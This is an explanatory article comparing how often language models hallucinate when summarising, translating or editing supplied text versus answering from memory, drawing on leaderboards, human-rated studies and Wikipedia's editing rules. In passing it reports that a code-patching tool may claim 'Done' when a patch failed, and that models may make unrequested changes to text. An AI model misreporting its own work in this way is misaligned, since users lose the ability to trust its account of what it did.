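# Are language models less error-prone when they edit, translate or summarise a supplied text than when they write freely?

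## What is being compared, and why do people expect supplied text to be safer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write new text and to edit, translate or summarise existing text. The models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, an error that researchers call hallucination. Many users assume that this is mainly a risk when a model writes something new. A model asked for the life of a minor composer may invent much of it, but there seems to be little left to invent when it translates a finished biography into French.

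A *grounded transformation* is a task in which the user supplies a *source text* and asks the model to edit, translate, condense, simplify or reformat it. *Open generation* is a task in which the model writes or answers from what it learned in training, without a source text.

Much everyday use falls between grounded transformation and open generation. Someone who uploads a contract and asks when it expires has supplied a source text, but wants an answer, not a new version of the contract. A model with web search fetches its own sources, which the user did not choose and may never open. Developers often call the practice of adding relevant material to the prompt retrieval-augmented generation. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, sorts such cases by whether the answer must agree with a supplied document or with facts about the world. It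 puts web search in the second group, along with answering from memory. That division seems sensible. It places the contract question close to grounded transformation and web search closer to open generation, although a model that summarises the pages it has found is doing some of each. Cheng and colleagues expect practical work, such as analysing financial reports, to need both abilities.

### Kinds of error

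Suppose a user asks a model to summarise this notice:

> The town library will close on 3 March for repairs to its roof. The council expects the work to take six weeks. Until the library reopens, members can return books to the museum next door.

The model returns:

> The library, which opened in 1911, will close on 3 March for four weeks of roof repairs.

"Four weeks" is a *contradiction* because it conflicts with the source text. "Opened in 1911" is an *unsupported statement* because it has no basis in the notice, though it may well be true. Leaving out the museum is an *omission*, at least if the summary is for people with library books at home. Every summary leaves things out, so leaving something out is an error only if the summary should have included it, and careful readers can disagree about what should be included.

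Now suppose that the clerk who typed the notice made a mistake, and the council actually expects four weeks. On this point the summary has *factuality*, which is agreement with the world, but lacks *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source text. A summary that gave six weeks would have been faithful but false. Which matters more depends on the job. Faithfulness matters more in translating a witness statement, for example, because the translator should keep the witness's mistakes.

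Another kind of error in editing is an *unrequested change*, an alteration to a part of the text that the user did not ask the model to touch. For example, a model asked only to check spelling might also change "expects the work to take six weeks" to "the work will take six weeks", which turns an estimate into a promise.

Researchers often use other terms for the first two errors. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one, and they note that extrinsic hallucinations are often accurate. Omission fits neither term, since both describe statements that appear in the output.

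### How a model returns an edited text

A language model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it uses everything so far (the instruction, the source text and whatever it has already written) to assign a probability to every token that could come next, then picks one and adds it to the sequence. This procedure has no command for copying text, so when a user asks a chatbot to fix the commas in a 2,000-word report, the model normally generates all of the roughly 2,000 words afresh. Most of them match the original because having the original in the input makes them by far the most likely continuation.

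In a word processor, by contrast, paragraphs that nobody touches stay the same. In the chatbot's version, any sentence could have changed, though the chance for each is usually tiny. Some tools avoid this by having the model write only the changes, which ordinary software then applies to the file. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, the company's guide for developers, mentions one such tool for code, apply_patch, and advises developers to check its results because it may report "Done" even when the patch has failed.

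### The case for the belief

The best argument for trusting a model more with supplied text is that it doesn't have to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses. In an example on Wikipedia's information page on large language models, a user told Gemini that greater-toothed pademelons, which do not exist, can be seen in wildlife preserves in Queensland. Gemini agreed and added that the animals are shy and nocturnal, details it took from a real species of pademelon. If the user had instead asked for a German translation of the sentence, Gemini would not have needed to know anything about the animal, because a translation can be accurate even when the original sentence is false.

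In an earlier prompting guide for developers, preserved on NowComment, OpenAI wrote that "a sheet of notes can help a student do better on a test" and that reference text can likewise help a model answer "with fewer fabrications". The Wikipedia editor JPxG reached a similar view from practice, writing in *LLM demonstration* that errors become "much more likely" when a task needs extensive knowledge or analysis of something "that you don't type into the prompt window".

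People also expect supplied text to be safer because it gives the model less freedom. There are countless ways to write a correct essay on the causes of the First World War, and at least as many ways to write a wrong one that sounds just as good, whereas a paragraph with its spelling corrected has roughly one right form. A translation has more right forms and a summary more still, so this argument is strongest for light editing and weaker for the other two. Alansari and Luqman report that hallucination appears mainly in open-ended generation, but they are contrasting it with tasks such as labelling a review as positive or negative, where the model only selects from a fixed list. They count translation and summarisation among the tasks in which hallucination does occur. Within summarisation, they judge summaries that paraphrase to be more prone to it than summaries assembled from whole sentences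 of the source, which fits the idea that freedom is part of the problem.

Finally, a reader can check the output against the supplied text. Anyone with the library notice can check "four weeks" in a few seconds. When a model writes freely, the reader must first find a source to check against, and the model may have invented the references it offers. Aalto University's *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a page from a course on working with language models, says that asking for answers based on specific documents can "make claims easier to check", but does not guarantee that the model will stick to the documents or that the documents are accurate.

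These arguments are reasonable and probably at least partly right, but they mostly address errors caused by missing knowledge. They give much less reason to expect a model to leave the facts in a supplied text unchanged. Working from a source also allows errors that free writing does not, such as omitting a sentence of the source.

### Who acts on it

English Wikipedia's editors have written a version of this belief into their rules. Their first guideline on language models, dated November 24, 2025, was narrow. It told editors not to use them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The volunteers accepted a much broader guideline on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and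 that support was overwhelming. The rule now prohibits using models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. It was still in force in October, when IBTimes UK covered it in *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

Wikipedia's copyediting exception, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (March 27, 2026), lets editors use a model "to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing" and adopt some of the suggestions after human review, "provided the LLM does not introduce content of its own". Four days earlier, Adair had quoted a looser version with "refinements" in place of "basic copyedits", and a mirror of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has the same looser wording. The editors therefore appear to have tightened the exception almost at once. Their information page limits it to spelling,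 punctuation, capitals, simple formatting, and small local fixes such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting and is banned. The guideline also includes a caution that models "can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning".

The exception for translation covers articles from other language editions of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires editors to know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, to remove all hallucinations, and to check that the English text fairly reflects the sources cited in the original. They must also follow the usual attribution rules. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* suggests that these concerns are justified.

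The editors' rule also forbids some tasks that use a supplied text. A model that condenses a newspaper report into a new paragraph for an article is generating article content, and a model that polishes somebody else's paragraph beyond the basics is rewriting it, so both break the rule. The editors allow work that a particular person is well placed to check, because that person wrote the original or can read its language. They seem to rely more on the right reviewer catching errors than on errors being rare.

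Other Wikipedia editions vary in the exceptions they allow. The German edition's ban, which almost two-thirds of voters backed in February 2026, allows machine translation and AI-assisted error detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A model that only points out errors can't make unrequested changes to the text. The Ukrainian edition adopted a guideline in May with much the same two exceptions as the English one, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Spanish Wikipedia makes no exception for refinement or translation, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*, so its editors evidently do not think that supplied text makes a model safe enough.

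The companies that build the models also recommend supplying documents. OpenAI's current guide recommends it to give the model access to data outside its training set and to "constrain the model's response to a specific set of resources" that the developer has picked. For documents above 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* suggests asking the model to extract word-for-word quotes before doing the task. It also suggests telling the model to use only the supplied documents, not its general knowledge, and having it look for a quote to support each claim in its draft and remove any claim without one. Anthropic also sells Citations, a feature that splits a customer's documents into sentences and has the model cite them in its answer. The company says this will "minimize hallucinations".

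This advice supports the belief less than it seems to. It includes instructions to quote, verify and retract, which would be unnecessary if putting a document in the prompt were enough. Most of it also concerns drawing answers, analyses or new drafts from documents. Supplying the document plausibly helps there, because the model would otherwise work from memory, but this doesn't show whether a model asked to tidy a text will preserve its meaning.

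### Three claims in one

"Safer" can mean at least three things here, and they can come apart.

One claim is that models make *fewer* errors when they have a source text. This is a claim about error rates, which depend on what one counts. A published hallucination rate may be the share of outputs, of individual statements or of questions that involve something invented. A summary of thirty statements with one invention among them has a rate of 100% if one counts outputs and about 3% if one counts statements. Omissions also complicate the comparison, because a model writing freely has no source text to omit anything from.

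Another claim is that the errors are *milder*. A low error rate would not establish this, because the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. A misplaced comma in an edited letter is less serious than an invented court case, but dropping the word "not" from a dosage instruction could kill someone.

The last is that the errors are *easier to catch*. The source text makes checking possible, but somebody still has to do it. People usually ask for a summary because they do not want to read the whole document, and for a translation because they cannot read the original. On their information page, Wikipedia's editors describe a user who does a spot check, sees no problems, and is then inclined to accept the rest. The person who wrote the library notice would spot "four weeks" immediately, but a member who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it, and arrives two weeks early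 to find the door locked.

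## Do the same models make fewer errors when the text is supplied?

The claim about error rates can be tested by giving a model the same questions twice, once with a document that contains the answers and once without, and counting the mistakes. More often, researchers give a model two different tests, one with documents and one without. The gap between the scores then depends partly on the documents and partly on how hard each test is, and these two effects can be difficult to separate.

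### Fifteen models on two tests

The FACTS Leaderboard, which Google released in December 2025, allows such a comparison. Cheng and colleagues scored 15 models on four tests, two of which matter most here.

In the grounding test, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must answer a question about it, summarise it or rewrite it using only that document. For example, one document covers how American federal courts have handled medical marijuana cases, and the user wants to know what the First Circuit concluded. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then judge the response. They fail it if it contains even one unsupported claim. They also fail responses that dodge the request, because otherwise a model could do well by writing "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user wants to know the reasons.

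The memory test has 2,104 short factual questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The model must answer without documents or web search, and an automatic judge compares its answer with the known one.

Eleven of the 15 models scored higher on grounding than on memory. On average, the models gave passing responses to 56% of the grounding requests and answered 40% of the memory questions correctly. GPT-5 mini had the largest gap, at 42 points. The four exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro (69.0% on grounding against 76.4% on memory), Grok 4 (54.7% against 58.6%), GPT-4.1 (45.6% against 51.5%) and o3 (36.2% against 57.1%).

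The scores give some support to the belief that models make fewer errors when the text is supplied, but less than its holders might expect. Even the best model on the grounding test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed about a quarter of the time. The scores also suggest that recalling facts and sticking to a document are rather separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 31% of the memory questions and passed on 70% of the grounding requests, while o3 scored far higher on memory and far lower on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 5 points lower on grounding. If later models followed the same pattern, supplying a text would help less and less.

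### Why the two scores are not on one scale

Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the memory questions hard. They started with questions that reflect the interests of many users, picked those on the least common topics, and kept only the ones that five strong open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) all got wrong. The grounding requests were not filtered this way, and their writers had instructions to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creativity. This difference in difficulty must account for some of the 11-to-4 result. Someone who asks a model ordinary questions will see fewer errors than the memory questions produced.

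The scoring also counts it as a miss when a model declines to answer. That is reasonable for measuring how much a model knows, but less so for measuring how often it misleads people, because declining to answer doesn't mislead anyone. GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of the memory questions correctly, but it declined to answer 68%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 16%. When given a document, it failed 42% of the time.

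The table applies the same subtraction to all 15 models. "Wrong from memory" is what remains after removing correct answers and abstentions, so it may include a few answers that the judge could not grade.

| Model | Right from memory (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong from memory (%) | Failed with a document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 25.8 |
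| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 45.3 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 5.1 | 64.3 | 30.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 37.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.8 | 38.2 |
| o4 mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
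| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3 | 45.1 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 41.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 14.4 | 69.9 | 56.9 |

By this measure the result reverses, even though Cheng and colleagues had selected the memory questions for difficulty. Eight models gave wrong answers from memory clearly less often than they failed with a document, and four did the opposite. For the other three (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o4 mini), the two figures differ by no more than two points.

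The original scores measure how often users get what they asked for, and documents improve those scores a great deal for most models. The table comes closer to measuring how often users get something false, although its last column slightly overstates this because it includes the vague responses.

### One bad statement in a long answer

The grounding test is also harsher because a single mistake fails the whole response, which may contain ten or twenty statements. The answer to a memory question is one fact, so the model can make only one mistake.

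It is possible to put the two on a more equal footing with an assumption about length. Suppose a response contains *n* statements and each has the same independent chance *p* of being unsupported. The chance that all of them are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the share of responses that fail is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives *p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*).

Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the grounding requests. Assuming ten statements per response, that is about 3.6% of statements, compared with wrong answers to 22% of the memory questions. On the same assumption, a summariser that makes errors in 9% of its summaries would get about 0.9% of its statements wrong.

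The 3.6% estimate for Gemini 3 Pro is more likely to be too low than too high, because it assumes that errors are independent and they probably cluster. A model that misreads a table, for example, may get four figures wrong at once. If each failed response contained exactly one bad statement, the rate per statement would be 3.1%, the lowest possible. If every statement in the failed responses were bad, it would be 31%. The true rate is presumably much nearer the bottom of that range.

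The error rate per statement appears several times lower when models work from a supplied text than from memory, but this comparison is unfair to free writing. When a model writes an essay freely, most of its statements are much easier to get right than the name of the harmonica player on *The Rockford Files*, and it can leave out what it doesn't know. A fair test would compare the error rate per statement in whole essays with that in whole summaries.

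The error rate per statement matters most to a reader who wants one date from a summary, but someone who plans to forward the whole summary to a client needs to know the chance that it contains any error, which grows with length. At Gemini 3 Pro's estimated error rate per statement, about two-thirds of thirty-statement responses would contain at least one error.

### How far to trust the judges

A short answer is easy to mark because the judge can compare it with the correct answer. Finding an unsupported claim in a long response is much harder, and the grounding judges are not very good at it.

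Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human raters on 320 responses. They published precision, recall and similar scores, from which the counts here are derived. The human raters found 68 of the responses, or 21%, to be ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 responses, including 33 of those 68. GPT-5 flagged 115, including 46 of the 68. By the human raters' standard, most of the responses that each judge flagged were grounded. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the humans 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5.

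These mistakes do not cancel out. The two judges flagged an average of 30% of the responses, eight percentage points more than the humans did. If they were equally strict across the leaderboard, the failure rates in the last column of the table are too high by about that much. After a correction, most of the eight models that did better from memory would do about equally well either way, but o3 and GPT-5 mini would still do better from memory. Some of the "false alarms" could also be real errors that the human raters overlooked, since checking a long response against a long document is tedious.

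The judges may also have favoured models from their own companies. Models tend to rate their own output too highly, and Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to reduce that bias. But the four highest grounding scores belong to models from those two companies, and two of the four are the judges themselves. The other OpenAI models did badly, so this is weak evidence of favouritism, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences in score.

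### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Many people use AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for figures on how often models make errors when answering from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's headline "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

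Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of the questions wrongly. To get from the published rate to the share of all questions, multiply it by the share that the model did not get right:

wrong answers among all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the model had the highest accuracy the firm had measured, 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, but wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%.

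Even specialist publications can misdefine the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, defines it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which add up to 142%. The rate applies only to the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Gemini answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% accuracy and a 58% rate, answered about 33% wrongly. The difference between the models is therefore about seven percentage points, compared with 30 in their hallucination rates.

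The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. The AA-Omniscience formula, applied to the FACTS memory questions, gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 94% and Claude 4.5 Opus a rate of 80%. Yet Gemini gave wrong answers to 22% of those questions and Claude to more than 55%. Gemini's rate is higher only because the formula excludes correct answers from the denominator. Gemini got so many questions right that few were left, and it guessed at nearly all of those.

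At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the benchmark's earlier version, at 1%. A model that small cannot know much, so it must have declined to answer almost everything it did not know. Its low rate therefore does not show whether it can write a reliable essay.

### Two memory tests, two verdicts

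Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus appear in both sets of results, so we can check how much the conclusion about supplied text depends on the memory test.

Gemini answered 22% of the FACTS questions wrongly from memory and had a 31% failure rate with documents, so it seems safer without them. But it answered 40% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly from memory, which makes the documents look safer. Claude shows the opposite pattern. It answered 55% of the FACTS questions and 33% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly from memory, and had a 38% failure rate with documents. For both models, whether a source text seems to reduce errors depends on which of two respectable memory tests is used. The settings may have differed somewhat between the tests, but that seems unlikely to explain swings of about 20 points in opposite directions.

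A model's error rate from memory therefore depends on what people ask and on how readily the model answers "I don't know", so it is not really a fixed figure that can be compared with the model's error rate when given a document.

### Where memory errors stand now

All 15 models in the FACTS comparison are at least a year old, and memory scores have since risen a lot. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best model then had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54. The benchmark's questions have changed slightly since then, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the revision lowered scores by two points on average, so it cannot explain the rise.

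Models have achieved this in different ways. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered or only partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, 68% on the current version, but its net score of 46 means that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is only 4%, so it cannot have answered more than about 4% of the questions wrongly, however few it answered correctly.

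At least one of the newest models is less cautious than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at 59%, and finds that only Claude Fable 5.2 has higher accuracy. If that ranking included Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra must get at least 68% of questions right, and so answers no more than about 19% wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, so the share of questions answered wrongly fell by almost half or more. The models seem to have differed mainly in how often they guessed.

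The benefit of supplying a text depends on how readily the model guesses. If it guesses freely, a document that contains the answer may prevent a false statement. A cautious model such as Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer false statements to begin with, so the document mostly lets it answer questions to which it would otherwise have said "I don't know". That is still very useful, but it isn't the reduction in false statements that people have in mind when they call supplied text safer.

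### When people do the marking

*AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) compared answering from memory with summarising. Twelve models, ranging from small ones built for Arabic to GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, each answered 300 Arabic questions without any context and summarised 100 Arabic news articles. Two native speakers marked each output, and an expert settled disagreements.

The results went both ways. Allam, a seven-billion-parameter model built for Arabic, had the best average hallucination score on the questions, 0.382, and did better still on the summaries, with 0.215. Fanar, another Arabic model, did worse on summaries in at least one respect. Its score for factual errors was 0.837 on the questions and 1.215 on the summaries. (These are not percentages. The markers looked for several kinds of error in each output, and the scores add up the rates for each kind, so a total can exceed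 1.)

The comparison has some of the same problems as FACTS. The markers looked for seven kinds of factual error in the answers and five in the summaries, and only some kinds appear on both lists. The summaries also contain more facts than the answers, which gives a model more chances to make errors. To account for this, Alansari and Luqman added a measure of "hallucination density", which relates errors to the number of facts in a summary. Fanar's higher error total for summaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a given statement in them was less reliable than one in its answers.

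The types of error are more informative. In the answers, the most common errors were claims that conflict with known facts, followed by vague or imprecise answers and by wrong dates, numbers and names, as one would expect from a model that guesses when it lacks knowledge. In the summaries, the most common errors were invented content and statements that conflict with the article. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the conflicts with the article, because the model had the correct information in its input. Most of the models were small, and 100 articles is not many, so the exact scores are probably a poor guide to the best current systems. But the study shows that supplying a text can replace one kind of error with another, in addition to any effect it has on the total.

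### The same questions with and without help

The closest thing to a direct test in the FACTS work is its web search section, where a model has to find its own sources. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so its score without search on the remaining 1,884 questions was zero. With search, it answered 60.0% correctly, declined to answer 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong.

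The way the questions were selected exaggerates the rise from 0% to 60%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably have got some of the missed questions right on another attempt, so a second run without search would also have scored above zero. The questions were also meant to need a search.

An earlier test in the same work gave a more modest result. Roughly half of the final questions come from a set that Cheng and colleagues made by replacing a name with a description, such as "John Lennon" with "Yoko Ono's spouse" in "What is the birthplace of John Lennon?" Before removing the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer, they tested the Gemini models of the time on this set. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it.

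The eight-point gain is modest, and supplying the right document would probably help more. A model that searches can look for the wrong thing, or find the right page and miss the relevant line, and either can happen at each step of the question. A user who pastes in the correct page removes most of that difficulty. However, the comparison counts only correct answers, so we can't tell whether the other 62% were wrong answers or abstentions. A model that has just read several web pages might well guess more often instead of abstaining.

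It seems fairly clear that supplying the right material helps a model answer more questions correctly. It is less clear how much this reduces false answers, because a cautious model would have declined many of those questions without that material.

Translation and editing can't be tested directly, with and without the supplied text, because both tasks require it. A model can answer a question about John Lennon without his biography, but it can't translate the biography without having it. The best available substitute is to count the errors in translations, edits and summaries separately, and compare them with the errors in what the same model writes from memory at similar length and on similar subjects. This comparison is still uneven, because a model writing from memory can leave out facts it is unsure of, while a model translating a text has to deal with every sentence, including the ones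 it finds hard.

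## How often do summaries contain something the source does not say?

Researchers have counted errors in summaries more often than in translations or edits, and many of the counts come from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. Since 2023 it has run a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Vectara also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial reason to show that the problem is common and that its detector is good at finding it. However, its staff helped write the two studies that expose the detector's weaknesses most clearly.

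### How the leaderboard works

Vectara first sends each model a series of articles with the same prompt. It tells the model to write a concise, factual summary using only the information in the passage, with the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must keep the tone of the original and be no more than a fifth as long. If the text is unreadable or too thin to summarise, the model should reply with a set sentence declining the task.

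A second program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares each summary with its article and scores the summary between 0 (unfaithful) and 1 (fully consistent). The summarising model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Omissions do not count as hallucinations.

The rules are stricter than most users would want. The library notice announced six weeks of repairs from 3 March, so a helpful summariser might say that the building should reopen in mid-April. The notice implies this, so the statement is supported, but a model that writes it has broken the instruction not to infer.

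Vectara also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. Refusals do not count as hallucinations, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining the hardest articles, but this would also lower its answer rate.

### Short texts and long ones

Until late 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Half of them had fewer than about 217 words and a quarter had 42 or fewer (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Summaries of such short documents leave little room for error. Content filters blocked some documents for some models, so the leaderboard based its rates on the 831 that every model had summarised.

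By August 2025 the best scores on this set were very low, with hallucination rates of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 1.5% for GPT-4o. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* based its headline on the difference between the last two, which it put at 0.09 percentage points, or about one summary in a thousand.

Vectara replaced the documents in November 2025, partly because so many of the top models had similar scores. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are what the company calls high-complexity texts, such as a technical manual on how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how it starts up. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking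 the results.

Several models have scores on both sets, but for some of them the company's announcement of the new set says only that the rate was above 10%.

| Model | Short texts, August 2025 (%) | New set, November 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 (4.9 with minimal reasoning) | above 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | above 10 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | above 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 (7.7 for a later version) | above 10 |

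Gemini 3 Pro, which came out just before the new leaderboard, added something the source did not say in 13.6% of its summaries. It answered 22% of Google's memory questions wrongly, which is a higher rate, though a share of summaries is not directly comparable with a share of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for summaries was also above 10%. All of these models are now about a year old, and their successors' rates may differ.

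An article's length and difficulty both seem to affect how often its summary contains a hallucination. When Vectara sorted the new articles into ten groups by length, summaries of longer articles generally had higher hallucination rates. Summaries of complex articles had consistently higher rates than those of simple ones. Longer articles also permit longer summaries, which have more room for error, but this probably explains only part of GPT-5's increase from 1.4% to 10%. If its error rate per statement had stayed the same, its summaries would have needed seven or eight times as many statements to produce that increase.

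The articles' length and difficulty cannot fully explain the change either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested on the same harder articles and its rate hardly changed. When the company changed the articles, it also added an explicit ban on inference to the prompt. Perhaps Flash-Lite followed the stricter instructions closely enough to offset the harder material, and the other models did not.

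### Why did reasoning models do badly?

Most of the models with rates above 10% are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They are usually better than other models at mathematics and programming. The same pattern in summarising had appeared on the old set, where DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 3.9% and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that followed it, had 14.3%. Alibaba's Qwen models had a rate of 3.0% without reasoning and 16.1% with it.

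One possible explanation is that reasoning leads a model to draw conclusions and then report them as if they were in the article. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes a test of this. For each article, the company's researchers put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it in writing the summary. If the reasoning was causing R1's errors, it should have caused errors in V3's summaries too. But V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When they instead told V3 to think step by step, its rate fell to 1.5%.

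The old leaderboard also has results for some models at different levels of reasoning effort, and these do not suggest that more reasoning raises the rate. GPT-5's rate was 4.9% with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with a lot. OpenAI's o4-mini had 6.8% at low effort and 5.1% at high effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was practically the same with and without extended thinking. It therefore seems more likely that the training of R1 and some similar models changed how they write summaries. Vectara also suspects R1's training, but calls this a hypothesis.

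Researchers at the University of Hong Kong found only small differences on a separate test, in which higher scores are better. Claude 4 Opus scored 96 for faithfulness without extended thinking and 92 with it, while its factuality score rose from 64 to 73. GPT-5 scored 100 for faithfulness in both modes tested. Every faithfulness score in the ranking is a multiple of four, so the test may have had only 25 items, in which case a four-point gap is a single item.

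Another explanation is that reasoning models write longer summaries. On the old set, this doesn't hold for DeepSeek, because R1's summaries averaged 77 words and V3's averaged 88. It could explain part of the increase for Qwen, whose reasoning model wrote summaries about three times as long as those of its non-reasoning counterpart. At a constant error rate per word, that would raise the hallucination rate from 3% to nearly 9%, still well short of the observed 16%.

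The detector, HHEM, could also be biased against the way reasoning models write. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* rescored the same summaries using pairs of large language models as judges, following the method of an earlier version of Google's grounding test. The judges gave R1 a hallucination rate of 3% to 4%, compared with 14.3% from HHEM, but this was still higher than the 2% to 3% they gave V3. Among OpenAI's models, HHEM gave the reasoning model o1 a higher rate than GPT-4o (2.4% against 1.5%), while every pair of judges gave o1 a lower one. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say that reasoning makes models less faithful.

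### Additions that happen to be true

To settle the disagreement about R1, Vectara picked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one DeepSeek model's summary but not the other's. Five people read all 100 summaries and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's, so HHEM's high rate for R1 was not due to false alarms.

Most of R1's hallucinations were harmless, however. The readers labelled them "benign", a term from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024). *FaithBench* uses it for an addition that the source text does not support but that agrees with common knowledge or sound reasoning, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. For example, an article about the programme *Weekly Idol* named its two hosts, and R1 correctly added that the show was South Korean. In a text from March 2020 that gave case numbers for "the disease", R1 wrote "COVID-19". It also changed "plants"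 to "cannabis" in a story about a police search of a "grow house".

Of R1's 46 summaries with hallucinations, 33 had only benign ones, compared with seven of V3's 19. That leaves 13 summaries with worse errors for R1 and 12 for V3. R1's extra hallucinations therefore seem to have been almost entirely true background information that the prompt had told it to leave out, though the sample is small and Vectara warns that the way it chose the articles may exaggerate the benign share.

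This also explains much of the disagreement between HHEM and the other judges. With a simple prompt, a language model acting as judge agreed with the human readers on only 14% of R1's summaries, because it missed most of the benign additions. A judge that had to examine each sentence separately agreed on 78%. So rates of 14% and 4% can both reasonably describe R1, because the first includes true additions that the second mostly leaves out.

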